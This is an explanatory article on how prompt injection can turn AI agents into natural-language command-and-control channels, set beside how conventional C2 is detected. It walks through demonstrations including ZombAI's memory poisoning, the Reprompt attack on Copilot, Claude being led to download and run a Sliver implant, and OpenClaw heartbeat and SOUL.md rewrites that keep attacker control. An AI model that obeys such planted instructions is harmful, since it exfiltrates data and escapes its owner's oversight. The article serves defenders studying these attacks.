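# Natural language as a command and control channel for compromised AI agents

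## Command and control, AI agents and the three ways they meet

Command and control (C2) is the channel through which an attacker sends orders to a compromised system and receives results. A long intrusion usually needs one because attackers seldom know in advance what is on a machine, so they have to look around and decide what to take before sending the next order. The channel may have to stay open for months on someone else's network, and defenders have long caught intruders by detecting it. AI agents, which are language models connected to tools they can use without approval of each step, complicate detection. An attacker who takes over an agent can send it instructions in ordinary sentences, and the agent can carry them out with tools its owner has already given it.

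### An ordinary implant at work

Suppose an attacker has installed an implant, a small malicious program that receives and carries out orders, on an accountant's laptop. Once an hour the implant connects over the web to a server that the attacker rents and checks for orders. Security people call this repeated check-in a beacon. Most checks return nothing. One afternoon the server returns a short code that stands for "list the files in the Documents folder". The implant's author wrote a routine for that code, so the implant runs the routine, sends back the list and waits another hour. The attacker reads the list, picks out a spreadsheet and queues an order to upload it.

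Even this ordinary example leaves several traces that can be detected. The laptop is running a program that does not belong there. It contacts a server on a schedule, though it had no earlier reason to contact that server. The orders arrive in a private format that only the implant is built to read.

Attackers try to make their command and control (C2) messages blend in with normal traffic. ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lists C2 channels that carry orders and results inside web traffic, email and the lookups that turn domain names into addresses. Its entry on web services covers attackers who pass orders through popular websites, cloud services and social media. These orders are hard to spot because the victim's machines were probably talking to those services before the break-in, and the services usually encrypt their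 traffic. Results can come back the same way, for example as a comment on a forum or an edit to a shared document.

Attackers have long hidden commands inside legitimate services, and doing so requires no AI. The newer development, which is narrower than some headlines suggest, is that the software receiving the commands may now be able to act on prose.

### Why an agent can take orders from a stranger

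A chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it. An agent works in a loop. The language model receives a task and a description of the available tools, such as a shell (a program for running typed commands), a browser or a mailbox, and outputs a request to use one of them. The surrounding software runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model as more text, and the loop repeats until the task is finished. OpenClaw is a well-known example. MITRE's *OpenClaw Investigation* singles it out because it can make decisions and complete tasks across a user's systems without continuous human oversight.

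The weakness arises when the tool's result goes back to the model. If the tool fetched a web page, the page's text is now in the same input as the user's request. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), an essay for the policy site Lawfare, traces the weakness to this shared input. Conventional systems keep executable code apart from user data. A language model, however, processes a system command, an email and a retrieved document as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and nothing in its architecture marks which of them it should treat as instructions.

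Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older weakness in which an intruder types database commands into a field meant for something harmless, such as a surname, and a careless program passes them to the database as if they were its own. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never treats a surname as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to receive instructions and data separately. The NCSC, the British government's cyber security agency, says developers instead try scanning for injection attempts, training models to give real instructions priority over anything in the data that resembles one, and marking the data as data. In the agency's view, all three impose a distinction between instructions and data on "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two". ITPro's *NCSC issues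 urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's explanation that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". The agency thinks a complete fix may never come.

A well-trained model may ignore many planted instructions, but nothing guarantees that it will ignore them all. It learned to separate instructions from data during training, and that learned behavior can fail when the wording is unfamiliar. A properly written database query keeps the two separate regardless of wording.

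In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read later, and the agent follows them. In an example from The Record, a job applicant hides a line of text in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview, and the system acts on the line instead of just reading it. The applicant needs no direct access to the employer's computers. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind the Lawfare essay, contrasts this with direct injection, where the attacker is the person typing into the application. Direct injection appeared in September 2022 and indirect injection in 2023. In indirect injection the user is the victim, and malicious instructions on a single page can affect everyone whose application retrieves it.

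The NCSC suggests thinking of such a system as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. This picture is more useful for C2 because the attacker doesn't have to bring any capabilities, since the agent's owner has supplied them.

### From one planted sentence to a channel

A hidden line in a CV falls short of command and control because it does one thing and the applicant cannot change it after sending it. Brodt and colleagues use the word promptware for prompts built to behave like malware by exploiting an application's language model, and they name two conditions that promptware must meet before an attacker can control it remotely. It needs persistence, meaning the compromise outlasts a single exchange with the model, and the application must fetch text from the internet that the attacker can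 change. The attacker can then rewrite the instructions at any time, and the agent receives the new version the next time it fetches the text.

The first reported demonstration of natural-language command and control, known as ZombAI, dates to October 2024. A web page planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made it return repeatedly to a GitHub page for new commands.

Brodt and colleagues reviewed thirty-six incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and marked a C2 stage in only two of them, ZombAI and a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot called Reprompt. Most of the thirty-six were one-off thefts or manipulations. Reprompt persisted only for the length of a session, so the persistence condition is looser than it may sound.

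Two further cases in the same survey are easy to miscount as natural-language C2. Researchers used injected text to make Anthropic's computer-using Claude, and separately the coding agent Devin, run conventional malware, which then connected to a conventional C2 server. Natural language was used to get the malware running but not to control it afterwards, so the usual methods of detecting a C2 channel apply.

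### Three arrangements

News reports tend to use "AI-powered C2" for at least three different set-ups, and a defender who mixes them up will look in the wrong place.

| Arrangement | What the attacker has compromised | Who or what writes the orders | What interprets them | Are the orders natural language? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | A legitimate agent, through its input, memory or configuration | The attacker | The agent's language model | Yes |
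| AI relay | A machine that now runs ordinary malware | The attacker | The malware | Not necessarily; the malware needs only a format it can parse |
| Model-directed malware | A machine that now runs an implant | A language model, within limits that the attacker set beforehand | The implant | Only in part; the request to the model is prose, the answer is a command or a choice of action |

A hijacked agent is a legitimate agent that keeps taking instructions from an attacker in natural language. The machine need not contain any malicious program. The attacker writes something a colleague might have written, and the agent's model works out which tools to use and in what order. This is the only one of the three arrangements in which the attacker's instructions must be understood as language before they can take effect.

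In an AI relay, fairly traditional malware uses an AI service only to carry messages. SesameOp, a backdoor that Microsoft reported in November 2025, fetched its commands through an OpenAI API and ran them itself, without needing a model to interpret them. The design would hardly change if a file-sharing site replaced the AI service, so the relay is a close variant of the web-service channels that attackers used before language models were common.

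In model-directed malware, the attacker does not make the moment-to-moment decisions. The implant sends a description of its situation to a language model, which chooses the next action. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) analyses CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows implant in which up to four commercial models vote on that choice. Prose still crosses the network, but it travels from the victim's machine to the model's provider, whereas a hijacked agent receives it. The reply is something that a conventional program can execute. A defender who searches incoming web pages for suspicious sentences would therefore find nothing.

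Some cases fall near the boundaries between these categories. An attacker may install their own agent on a victim's machine, give it a goal and turn off the prompts that ask the user for permission. That agent interprets natural language, but it was never a legitimate assistant. For detection, it has more in common with an implant, because it is new software that the attacker had to install.

Some other cases involve both AI and C2 but fall outside this topic. Trend Micro published session logs from a botnet, a group of compromised machines under common control, whose operator gave every instruction to an AI assistant in Russian and never typed commands into the control console. The assistant turned each request into a standard command and sent it through the botnet's ordinary C2 interface, so no natural language reached the victims' machines. IBM analysed Slopoly, a C2 script that a language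 model had very probably written, judging by its abundant comments and tidy variable names, but who or what wrote a piece of malware does not determine how it receives commands.

### How MITRE classifies them

MITRE keeps a second catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks that involve AI systems. Two of its C2 techniques match arrangements in the table. *AI Agent* (AML.T0108) covers the hijacked agent. Adversaries abuse an agent already present on the victim's system, change its behaviour through prompt injection, and rely on its tools to "retrieve and execute the adversary's commands". They may keep control by altering the agent's configuration or poisoning its stored context, and they may tell it not to report its actions to the user. *AI Service API* (AML.T0096) covers the relay. The attacker's commands, and often the results, travel inside the normal traffic of an AI service's API, the interface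 through which other programs use the service.

Since September 2025 MITRE has also given each technique a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) page defines by the evidence behind it. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in an exercise or demonstration against a realistic system, and "Realized" that real attackers have used it in an incident. In the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) the levels are:

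| ATLAS technique | Arrangement | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent (AML.T0108) | Hijacked agent | Demonstrated |
| AI Service API (AML.T0096) | AI relay | Realized |

MITRE added a related technique, AI Service Web Interface (AML.T0114), to the catalogue in June 2026 at the level "Demonstrated". In this technique, malware operates a public AI assistant through a browser, has it fetch a page the attacker controls, and extracts its orders from the reply. No technique matches model-directed malware as closely. The nearest is Generate Malicious Commands (AML.T0102), which MITRE rates "Realized" and illustrates with LAMEHUG, malware that the hacking group APT28 used with a model hosted on Hugging Face. That technique covers a model that writes commands on request, which is a narrower role than deciding what to do next.

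The difference between "Demonstrated" and "Realized" is weak evidence of how common a technique is. The AI Service API entry cites only Microsoft's report on SesameOp, and one confirmed use does not make a technique common. "Demonstrated" also does not rule out that someone has hijacked an agent this way in a real attack. Confirmed incidents would be few if the technique were either rare or hard to detect, and defenders cannot tell from the label which is the case.

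### What the defender needs to know

Instead of putting an implant on the accountant's laptop, an attacker could hijack an agent that the company installed there to sort mail and file invoices. This would remove several of the signs that gave the implant away. No foreign program would run on the laptop. The agent would collect its orders from a site or mailbox that it visits anyway, and the order to list the Documents folder would be an ordinary English sentence, with no private code for an analyst to recognise.

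The agent still has to fetch the order from somewhere and open the folder, and the list has to leave the company for the attacker to see it. Each step can leave a record, although the record may look much like normal work.

The AI provider may also hold some of the evidence. If the agent's model runs in the cloud, the text of the order and the model's response pass through the provider's systems, and the victim may have no copy unless it chose to keep one. The same problem arises when malware uses an AI assistant as a relay. MITRE notes that when the malware works through the assistant's web page, detection shifts from monitoring accounts and API keys to monitoring browser automation, prompt content, the assistant's page fetches and the AI service's own telemetry (its operating records). The AI company holds much of this data, and the victim cannot access it.

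For each arrangement, the evidence must therefore show which signals disappear, which remain on the victim's network and machines, and which are instead recorded in someone else's logs.

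## How ordinary command and control is detected

Defenders can look for an implant like the one on the accountant's laptop both on the network and on the laptop itself. On the network, they can see where the laptop's traffic goes, how and when its programs open connections, how much data moves and sometimes the data itself. On the laptop, they can see which programs run and what they do. No single signal is strong evidence of an implant, and each can fail in a known way.

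### Where the traffic goes

The simplest check compares each destination with a list of addresses and domain names that earlier investigations tied to malware. It works when attackers reuse servers, because a report from one victim can then protect others. But the lists always lag. *MORTON* (Daihes, Tzaban and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that fewer than 20% of malicious domain names ever reach a blocklist. *BotScan* (2026) describes a search that found 896 live servers controlling botnets of internet-connected devices, 112 of which were missing from three popular threat feeds. Such servers are also hard to confirm. In a 20-day part of the study, the median server answered only one probe in ten.

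A new domain has no reputation to look up, so defenders treat newness itself as a signal. Oprea, Li and colleagues, in *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data*, built a detector around this idea and ran it on the web logs of a company with more than 100,000 machines. They kept only destinations that no machine in the company had contacted before and that fewer than about ten machines contacted that day. For destinations with automated traffic, they also checked the domain's age and how long its registration had left to run. Attackers tend to use recently registered domains, and they register them for short periods to lose less money if the campaign is shut down.

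Filtering by rarity alone left around 50,000 destinations a day, too many for any team to investigate by hand. The signal also fails completely when the destination is established and reputable. An attacker can send orders from a legitimate company's hacked web server, or through an account on a service that many employees use every day.

### Fingerprints of the software

Most C2 traffic now travels inside TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web pages. Before the encryption starts, the two sides exchange opening messages that list, among other things, the encryption methods they support, and these lists differ between programs. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) explains that a JA3 fingerprint is a short code computed from fields in the client's opening message. JA3S does the same for the server's reply. An implant with its own networking code may therefore produce a fingerprint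 that no browser in the company produces.

If a company decrypts web traffic at a proxy, it can also read the user-agent string, a line in each request that identifies the program that sent it. Oprea and colleagues found that a typical user's machine sent only seven to nine different strings. A string that almost nobody else in the company uses suggests unusual software.

Attackers can change these features easily. Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An (2026), in *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection*, estimate that altering the TLS fingerprint takes minutes. They studied 17,577 encrypted connections from 62 recorded infections with Cobalt Strike, a commercial toolkit for authorised security testing that intruders also use heavily. One of their classifiers relied most on the server's fingerprint. Many of the roughly 125 fingerprints in the data each appeared in only one campaign, so the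 classifier had largely memorised old campaigns and was little help in detecting new ones.

### The timing of check-ins

Company firewalls normally block connections that start outside, so an implant has to connect out to get orders. The simplest way to program this is with a timer, which makes the connections regular. Oprea and colleagues examined 43 backdoors linked to the hacking group APT1 and found fairly regular timing in 39 of them.

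To measure regularity, a defender lists the times at which one machine contacted one destination and calculates the gaps between them. *Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (2021) uses two basic statistics for this, the mean gap and the standard deviation of the gaps, which measures how far they typically stray from the mean. Suppose six successive gaps last 55, 61, 59, 65, 61 and 59 seconds. Their mean is 60 seconds and their standard deviation is 3. Dividing the second number by the first gives the coefficient of variation:

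3 ÷ 60 = 0.05

The division puts fast and slow beacons on the same scale. An implant that checks in every hour, give or take three minutes, also scores 0.05.

A person reading a news site might click quickly through a few pages, read one for four minutes and move on, leaving gaps of 2, 5, 1, 240, 8 and 104 seconds. The mean is again 60 seconds, but the standard deviation is 88 and the coefficient of variation is about 1.5. Sohail built a similar contrast into simulated traffic, with a coefficient below 0.05 for C2 in its default settings and a distribution with a coefficient of 1 for human browsing. Sohail chose these values rather than measuring them, but they are so far apart that the exact figures hardly matter.

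Attackers make this traffic less regular by adding jitter, a random variation in the waiting time. If each wait is chosen uniformly between 30 and 90 seconds, the coefficient rises to about 0.29. That is still much more regular than browsing, but the regularity takes longer to establish. *Simplifying Beacon Analysis through Big Data Analysis*, a blog post by the vendor Active Countermeasures, notes that ten minutes of such traffic contains between 6 and 20 connections, and that loading one old-fashioned website can produce as many. Over a full day, the same beacon would check in about 1,440 times and always wait between 30 and 90 seconds, a pattern few people's browsing would match. *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) recommends studying the whole distribution of waiting times, because jitter weakens a regular pattern without removing it.

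Accidents can do more damage to the statistic than jitter does. Suppose the accountant closes the laptop for an hour in the middle of an otherwise regular series of 60 gaps:

| Traffic | Mean gap (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular beacon | 60 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Beacon with waits spread evenly from 30 to 90 seconds | 60 | 17 | 0.29 |
| Person browsing | 60 | 88 | 1.5 |
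| Regular beacon with one hour-long interruption | 119 | 453 | 3.8 |

The interrupted beacon looks less regular than the person by this measure. Oprea and colleagues first tried a test based on the standard deviation but dropped it because one outlier could distort the result. They instead grouped similar gaps into a histogram and measured how far it was from that of a perfectly regular beacon. RITA, a widely used beacon-scoring tool, relies on statistics that a single long gap barely affects, such as the median distance from the median gap. It still needs enough connection records. Each one-minute run in Sohail's tests produced too few, so RITA gave even the simulated C2 traffic a score of zero.

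The harder problem is that much legitimate software also runs on timers. Programs look for updates, mail applications check for mail, and open web pages refresh themselves. Elastic, a company that sells tools for searching security logs, describes beaconing as "neither good nor evil by definition" and presents its own test as a way to narrow a search. Defenders can use timing to tell that a machine, rather than a person, is making the connections, but they still have to work out which of those connections are malicious.

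### A beacon detector and its error rates

MORTON, a detector that Daihes and colleagues built, looks for infected devices using a company's DNS logs, which record each time a device looks up the address behind a domain name. It first discards lookups of popular domains, then counts each device's remaining lookups hour by hour, so jitter of a few minutes has little effect on the totals. A mathematical transform then measures how strongly the device's activity repeats at each frequency, and a neural network uses those measurements to classify the device as infected or not.

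The researchers tested MORTON on a week of real logs from 16,000 devices in eight corporate networks. They assumed that all the devices were clean and simulated infections on 5% of them by adding artificial C2 lookups every 2 to 12 hours. With a false alarm rate of 1% of clean devices, MORTON caught 77% of the simulated infections. The core statistical test from an earlier detector, BAYWATCH, had a false alarm rate of at least 14.4% on the same data.

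That comparison is somewhat unfair to *BAYWATCH* (Hu, Jang and colleagues, 2016), because its core test was not meant to work alone. The paper used an eight-step filtering process to remove legitimate beaconing, and ran it on more than 30 billion web events from a company with over 130,000 devices.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate creates a lot of work for analysts when few devices are infected. Suppose ten of a company's 16,000 devices are infected. At MORTON's setting, the company would catch about eight of them and also flag about 160 clean devices. An analyst has to examine every flagged device, which is why *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) warns that error rates the field considers low still produce huge numbers of false alarms.

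Daihes and colleagues also ran MORTON for a week at two companies with 20,000 users. It flagged 77 devices, and the researchers confirmed a link to malicious activity for 62% of them using VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many security products. In its own test, BAYWATCH flagged 365 pairs of devices and domains, and its researchers confirmed 19% of them. Its false positives included a legitimate tool for stock traders that looked up its server every two minutes. Nobody knew how many infections the two companies had, so we can't tell from these figures how many each method missed.

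MORTON discarded any domain that was among the 500,000 most popular on the web or that at least 3% of the company's devices had looked up. Without a filter like this, the detector would raise too many alarms to manage. But the filter also means the detector never examines a beacon to a popular website, however regular the beacon is.

### How much data moves, and which way

Check-ins that find no orders tend to look the same, so they are the same size. Elastic shows a beacon from the attack tool Koadic that called home every ten minutes, sending and receiving almost the same amounts of data each time. Size can also reveal a beacon that timing would miss. Elastic's tests caught the malware Emotet, which used heavy jitter, because the amount of data it sent hardly varied.

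The direction of traffic can also help detection, because people browsing the web receive much more than they send, while a machine uploading stolen files does the reverse. In *Striking Back At Cobalt*, Parssegny, Mazel and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on such measurements to recognise Cobalt Strike without inspecting the contents of its traffic. Cobalt Strike's operators can load profiles that make its traffic resemble visits to Amazon or another well-known site. These profiles disguised the visible form of the requests, but idle check-ins still had a fixed minimum size and stolen data still had to be sent out.

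The classifiers reached average F1 scores between 0.78 and 1. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the malicious traffic and most of its alarms are correct. Results were worse on recordings of real attacks whose profiles were missing from the training data. The researchers had trained the classifiers on traffic that imitated jQuery, a code library, and the score on a real attack that did the same was 0.99.

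Nguyen-Huu and colleagues report less encouraging results for detectors that combine size, timing and TLS fingerprints. Their best F1 score was 0.878, but a rule that labelled every connection as C2 would have scored 0.711, because more than half the connections in their data were C2. With false alarms held to 1%, one combined classifier caught 13.2% of the C2 connections, and the classifier with the best F1 score caught none. Their harmless traffic came from the recordings of infected machines and not from a working office, so results at a real company could be better or worse. They also found that one mistake in preparing the data, which let information from the test recordings leak into training, would have raised an F1 score by 0.28, so published detection scores deserve some suspicion.

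An attacker can pad messages to disguise their size, but this makes communication slower and less reliable. Backups and photo uploads send far more data than they receive even when no attacker is involved.

### Known patterns in the content

A payload signature is a rule that matches a particular sequence of bytes or characters in traffic. Analysts who have taken apart the accountant's implant know the private format of its orders and can write a rule for it. Suricata, a common intrusion detection program, applies such rules, and Sohail ran it with a free set of 44,236.

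A signature match is strong evidence of malware, since innocent software rarely produces a malware family's private format by chance. But encryption hides the content, so the rules can check little of the traffic unless the company decrypts it on the way out. The rules also cover only formats that someone has already studied. Cobalt Strike's changeable profiles weaken signatures even on readable traffic, because two attackers using the same tool can send requests that look quite different.

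### What shows up on the machine

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors processes, files and connections on a machine for signs of attack. Its advantage over network monitoring is that it can record what the implant does after receiving an order.

EDR records which process started which. A word processor normally has no reason to start PowerShell, the Windows tool for running commands and scripts. If it does, a malicious document may be the cause. Some companies' own document macros also start PowerShell, though, and an implant started by an expected parent process leaves a less suspicious record.

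An implant also has to get onto the disk and survive a restart, so defenders look for new program files, scheduled tasks and changes to the list of programs that start with the computer. Installers and updaters routinely create all of these too. Attackers can avoid creating a file by loading their code straight into the memory of a running program. *Plug. Play. Persist. Inside a Ready-to-Go Havoc C2 Infrastructure* (2025) documents a case in which code injected this way sent the beacons. EDR can search memory for executable code that matches no file on the disk, but browsers constantly generate such code to run web pages quickly, so EDR must avoid flagging them.

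Linking each connection to the program that made it can help show which connections are suspicious. It is normal for a browser to contact an unfamiliar website, but it would be odd for a calculator to do so. Elastic groups its network records by machine and process for this reason. In a test on logs of activity by the hacking group NOBELIUM, its method picked out `rundll32.exe` and the two addresses it was contacting. That program is a normal part of Windows that runs code from other files, so a check of the program file would have found nothing wrong.

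### Orders hidden in trusted services

Reputation lists and popularity filters tend to let through orders sent over popular web services. MITRE ATT&CK lists this technique as *Web Service* (T1102) and divides it into three forms. In one-way communication, the implant reads orders from a public service and sends any results elsewhere. In bidirectional communication, it returns the results through the same service. The third form is a dead drop resolver, a post that contains the hidden address of the real C2 server rather than orders.

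HAMMERTOSS is a well-documented case of one-way communication. FireEye's *HAMMERTOSS* (2015) attributes this malware to APT29, a group FireEye suspected the Russian government of sponsoring. Each day the malware calculated the name of a different Twitter account and visited it. On most days the account did not exist, and the malware waited until the next day. To send commands, the attackers registered that day's account in advance and posted a link with a hashtag. The link led to a page, on GitHub in FireEye's example, with encrypted commands hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. The hashtag supplied part of the key. The malware then uploaded the results to a cloud storage account.

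Most of the network signals work poorly against this malware. Its traffic was encrypted and went to popular sites, and the attackers usually set it to check Twitter only on weekdays, when the victim's staff would be visiting Twitter too. It fetched the page with the picture through Internet Explorer, so the connection came from a program that people expect to access the web. It was easier to notice on the machine itself, because it ran commands through PowerShell in hidden windows.

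FireEye says little about how it discovered HAMMERTOSS, only that it "came across" the malware in early 2015. At publication, 5 of the 56 antivirus products on VirusTotal detected a public sample. According to FireEye, defenders needed a copy of the malware to work out which Twitter names it would use next and to decrypt the pictures. FireEye staff told SC Magazine that the group often kept HAMMERTOSS for when its other tools had stopped working, which would also have limited the chances of catching it. FireEye lists three earlier pieces of malware that relied on Twitter, with reports going back to 2009.

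The Turla group, which targets governments and diplomats, used Instagram as a dead drop. *Turla's watering hole campaign* (WeLiveSecurity, 2017), from the security company ESET, describes a malicious Firefox extension that searched the comments under a photo on Britney Spears's official account. It extracted the missing part of a shortened web link from a comment that looked like clumsy fan chatter, and the link led to the C2 server. The extension could then run files, copy files to and from the server, and list the contents of folders.

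ESET's researchers found the extension while monitoring websites, many of them belonging to embassies, that Turla had broken into to infect visitors. They did not detect it from its Instagram traffic, which they describe as hard to distinguish from legitimate use. The hidden link led to a server Turla had used before, which helped confirm the connection to the group, so checking the destination still worked once the link was followed. The link had received only 17 clicks that February, and ESET thought the operation might have been a test.

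For services like these, cyberbuff's *T1102* reproduces the detection advice to link network connections to unknown or suspicious processes on the machine. This makes sense when the destination does not look suspicious, but HAMMERTOSS and the Turla extension both worked through a browser, which removed part of the process evidence as well.

Most of these methods detect the machinery that carries orders, regardless of what the orders mean. A timing test, for example, could flag the accountant's laptop on a day when the attacker sent no orders. Payload signatures come closest to examining the message, but they only match a known format and don't interpret it. Anyone could read the tweet and the Instagram comment, but a person would not have recognised an order in either. Only a program with the right decoding routine could use them, and investigators could look for that program, its processes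 and its servers.

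## How a hijacked agent takes orders in plain language

The tweet and the Instagram comment were useless without a program written to decode them, but a hijacked agent's language model can act on a plain-language instruction directly. The attacker still has to keep delivering new instructions to the model and get its answers back.

### One order from start to finish

Suppose the agent that sorts mail at the accountant's company opens an invoice from an unknown sender and follows instructions planted in it. The attacker's foothold is brief, because the text drops out of the model's input when the task ends. The instructions therefore make the agent save a note somewhere it will read again, such as its long-term memory or its file of standing instructions. This note gives the attacker persistence, and it can direct the agent to a particular web page for more work instead of containing the orders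 itself.

The next morning the agent reads the note and opens the page, where an hour earlier the attacker wrote a request for a list of suppliers and their bank details. The model interprets the request, working out that the details are probably in old invoices, that the invoices are in the mailbox, and that one of its tools can search the mailbox. The agent then searches the mailbox, using access the company gave it, and sends the list to a place where the attacker can read it. The attacker reads the list and writes a new request on the page.

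The attacker has to gain a foothold and set up persistence only once. The agent then repeatedly fetches instructions, interprets them, acts on them and reports back, for as long as the attacker keeps writing and the agent keeps complying. An ordinary implant goes through much the same cycle, without the interpreting step.

### ChatGPT ZombAI

In October 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated ZombAI, in which ChatGPT kept returning to GitHub for orders. He described it in *AI Domination* on his blog, Embrace The Red. The user only had to open one GitHub page with ChatGPT for the planted instruction to enter its long-term memory. Rehberger had planned for ChatGPT to check for orders once a day, but for the demonstration he had it check whenever a conversation began. Each order had its own page, so a defender would not have seen repeated visits to a single address.

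The orders were harmless. One changed the name ChatGPT had stored for the user. Another made it draw a picture based on its stored memories of the user. Rehberger had already planted those memories too, including that the user was 102 years old.

Getting data out took more work than sending orders. OpenAI limited which sites ChatGPT could open in these circumstances, and ChatGPT could read the orders because they were on GitHub, which was permitted. But GitHub does not show users its server logs, so Rehberger could not read data that ChatGPT sent there. Rehberger had to find a different permitted site, one that let account holders see what visitors had sent. Orders and results therefore took different routes, as they did with HAMMERTOSS, and a defender who found one would not necessarily have found the other.

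### Why the survey found so few channels

Brodt and colleagues divide promptware attacks into seven possible stages. An attack starts with prompt injection and may go on to jailbreaking, or getting a model to do something its makers trained it to refuse. The attack may then explore its surroundings, establish persistence, set up C2 and spread to other agents or users. The last stage is the attacker's goal, usually data theft.

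Their survey of thirty-six incidents and studies counts how many stages each attack covered:

| Period | Cases | Cases with four or more stages | Cases with prompt-level C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 1 (ChatGPT ZombAI) |
| January 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 1 (Reprompt) |

The third column adds up to 22. The paper's abstract gives the total as "at least twenty-one", and its introduction gives fifteen, which matches the last period alone. No attack covered more than five stages. The researchers picked prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by other researchers. The rise therefore shows what people have managed to build, but it is weak evidence of how often criminals attack.

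About half of the thirty-six cases had persistence, so a lack of persistence can't be the whole reason that C2 was so rare. A simpler explanation is that many attackers had no further instructions to send. Brodt and colleagues note that attackers who write promptware often plan the later steps in advance for one particular application. If the target is a mail assistant and the goal is to steal certain messages, the first injection can contain the entire plan.

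Reprompt, the other case with a C2 stage, did let the attacker change the plan. According to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), researchers at the security company Varonis found that a single link could hijack a Copilot Personal session. Copilot then kept requesting new prompts from the attacker's server, so the attacker could give it new tasks during the session. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026.

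### Why attackers often switch to an implant

Brodt and colleagues found that most attacks that could run code on the victim's machine went on to use conventional C2. One example is Rehberger's 2024 demonstration against Claude Computer Use, described in Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs*. Rehberger set up a server for Sliver, a C2 toolkit, then planted instructions on a web page for Claude to download and start a Sliver implant. Claude objected to the first attempts as potentially dangerous, then followed a simpler request. When it could not find the download where it first looked, it searched for it, changed the file's permissions and ran it. The implant connected to the server, and Rehberger could then type commands on the machine without involving Claude.

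For an attacker who has got that far, an implant has several advantages. It runs the same command the same way every time, and it has no safety training that might make it refuse. It can keep working after the owner uninstalls the agent or clears its memory. It also comes with tools for tasks such as stealing passwords and moving to other machines. In *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*, a later demonstration by AI security researchers at Zenity Labs, they installed Sliver through a hijacked agent and gave a similar reason, that the attacker was "no longer bound by the agent's constraints".

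An implant follows orders more reliably than a prompted agent, but it is easier to detect because it adds a new file or process to the machine and makes its own connections to a server. Prompt-level control makes more sense for an attacker who would accept the agent ignoring some instructions to avoid leaving those traces, or who has hijacked an agent that can't run programs.

### OpenClaw and the scheduled wake-up

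ZombAI could do nothing until the user started a conversation. OpenClaw, which appeared in late 2025, runs continuously. By default, it wakes every 30 minutes to carry out any tasks in a file of standing instructions, a feature called a heartbeat. An attacker who adds a few lines to that file can make the agent check in for new orders 48 times a day with nobody at the keyboard.

*Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026), from the AI security company HiddenLayer, shows how an attacker could hijack an agent and send it orders. A user asked OpenClaw to summarise a web page, and text on the page made it run a script without asking for approval. The script added instructions to OpenClaw's heartbeat file that made it regularly visit the researchers' server, look for tasks and carry them out. One task made it send back its login keys for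 other services, which it stored unencrypted.

The planted lines kept their influence because OpenClaw copies text from files that the agent can edit into its system prompt, which gives the model its instructions at the start of each session. Once the attacker's lines are in one of those files, they reach the model alongside the owner's instructions.

McCauley and colleagues could run any command on the machine before they planted any standing instructions. They note that they could have done immediate damage at that stage, but they set up the heartbeat to demonstrate further weaknesses. In a real attack, the script would have left a download and a shell command for EDR to record, even if all the later orders were in prose.

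Zenity Labs planted text in a document that, when OpenClaw processed it, made the agent add a chat integration with a Telegram account the researchers controlled. They could then direct the agent by sending it messages. They had it find files on the victim's machine, send out the contents and delete the originals. They also had it create a Windows scheduled task that rewrote `SOUL.md`, the file that defines the agent's identity and limits, every two minutes. The new text sent OpenClaw to an outside address for further instructions, so removing the Telegram account would not have ended the researchers' control. Finally, they installed the Sliver implant, which gave them a third way in.

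Both demonstrations date from February 2026, the month MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four OpenClaw cases. Only HiddenLayer's case had a C2 channel that worked through prompts. In another, a researcher planted a poisoned skill, an add-on that gives the agent new abilities, and it drew more than 4,000 downloads in an hour. MITRE rated most of the techniques "Demonstrated". It gave the higher rating, "Realized", to attacks through the software supply chain and to theft of data through an agent's own tools.

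### Whether both conditions are necessary

The two conditions that Brodt and colleagues set for prompt-level C2, persistence and an application that fetches untrusted data, fit ZombAI exactly. They fit some of the other cases less well:

| Case | What stayed in place between orders | How the next order reached the model |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT ZombAI | An entry in long-term memory | ChatGPT opened a GitHub page |
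| Reprompt | Only the open session | Copilot requested it from a server |
| McCauley and colleagues | Lines in the heartbeat file | OpenClaw visited a server on a schedule |
| Zenity Labs, first channel | A new chat integration | The researchers sent a chat message |
| Exposed control interfaces, investigated by MITRE | Nothing that the researcher had planted | The researcher typed it into the agent's chat interface |

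Reprompt already stretches the persistence condition, and exposed interfaces stretch it further. A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels on the public internet and, by typing requests into the chat, gained full administrator rights inside the container, the isolated environment where the agent ran. An attacker who can return to an open panel with another request does not need to leave anything behind. Brodt and colleagues might reasonably reply that this is closer to using unsecured access than to infecting an agent. But they also write that an attacker without persistence must inject the instructions again for each interaction, which makes an attack harder to scale but not impossible. If an agent reads every incoming email, the attacker may be able to do this by sending another email each time.

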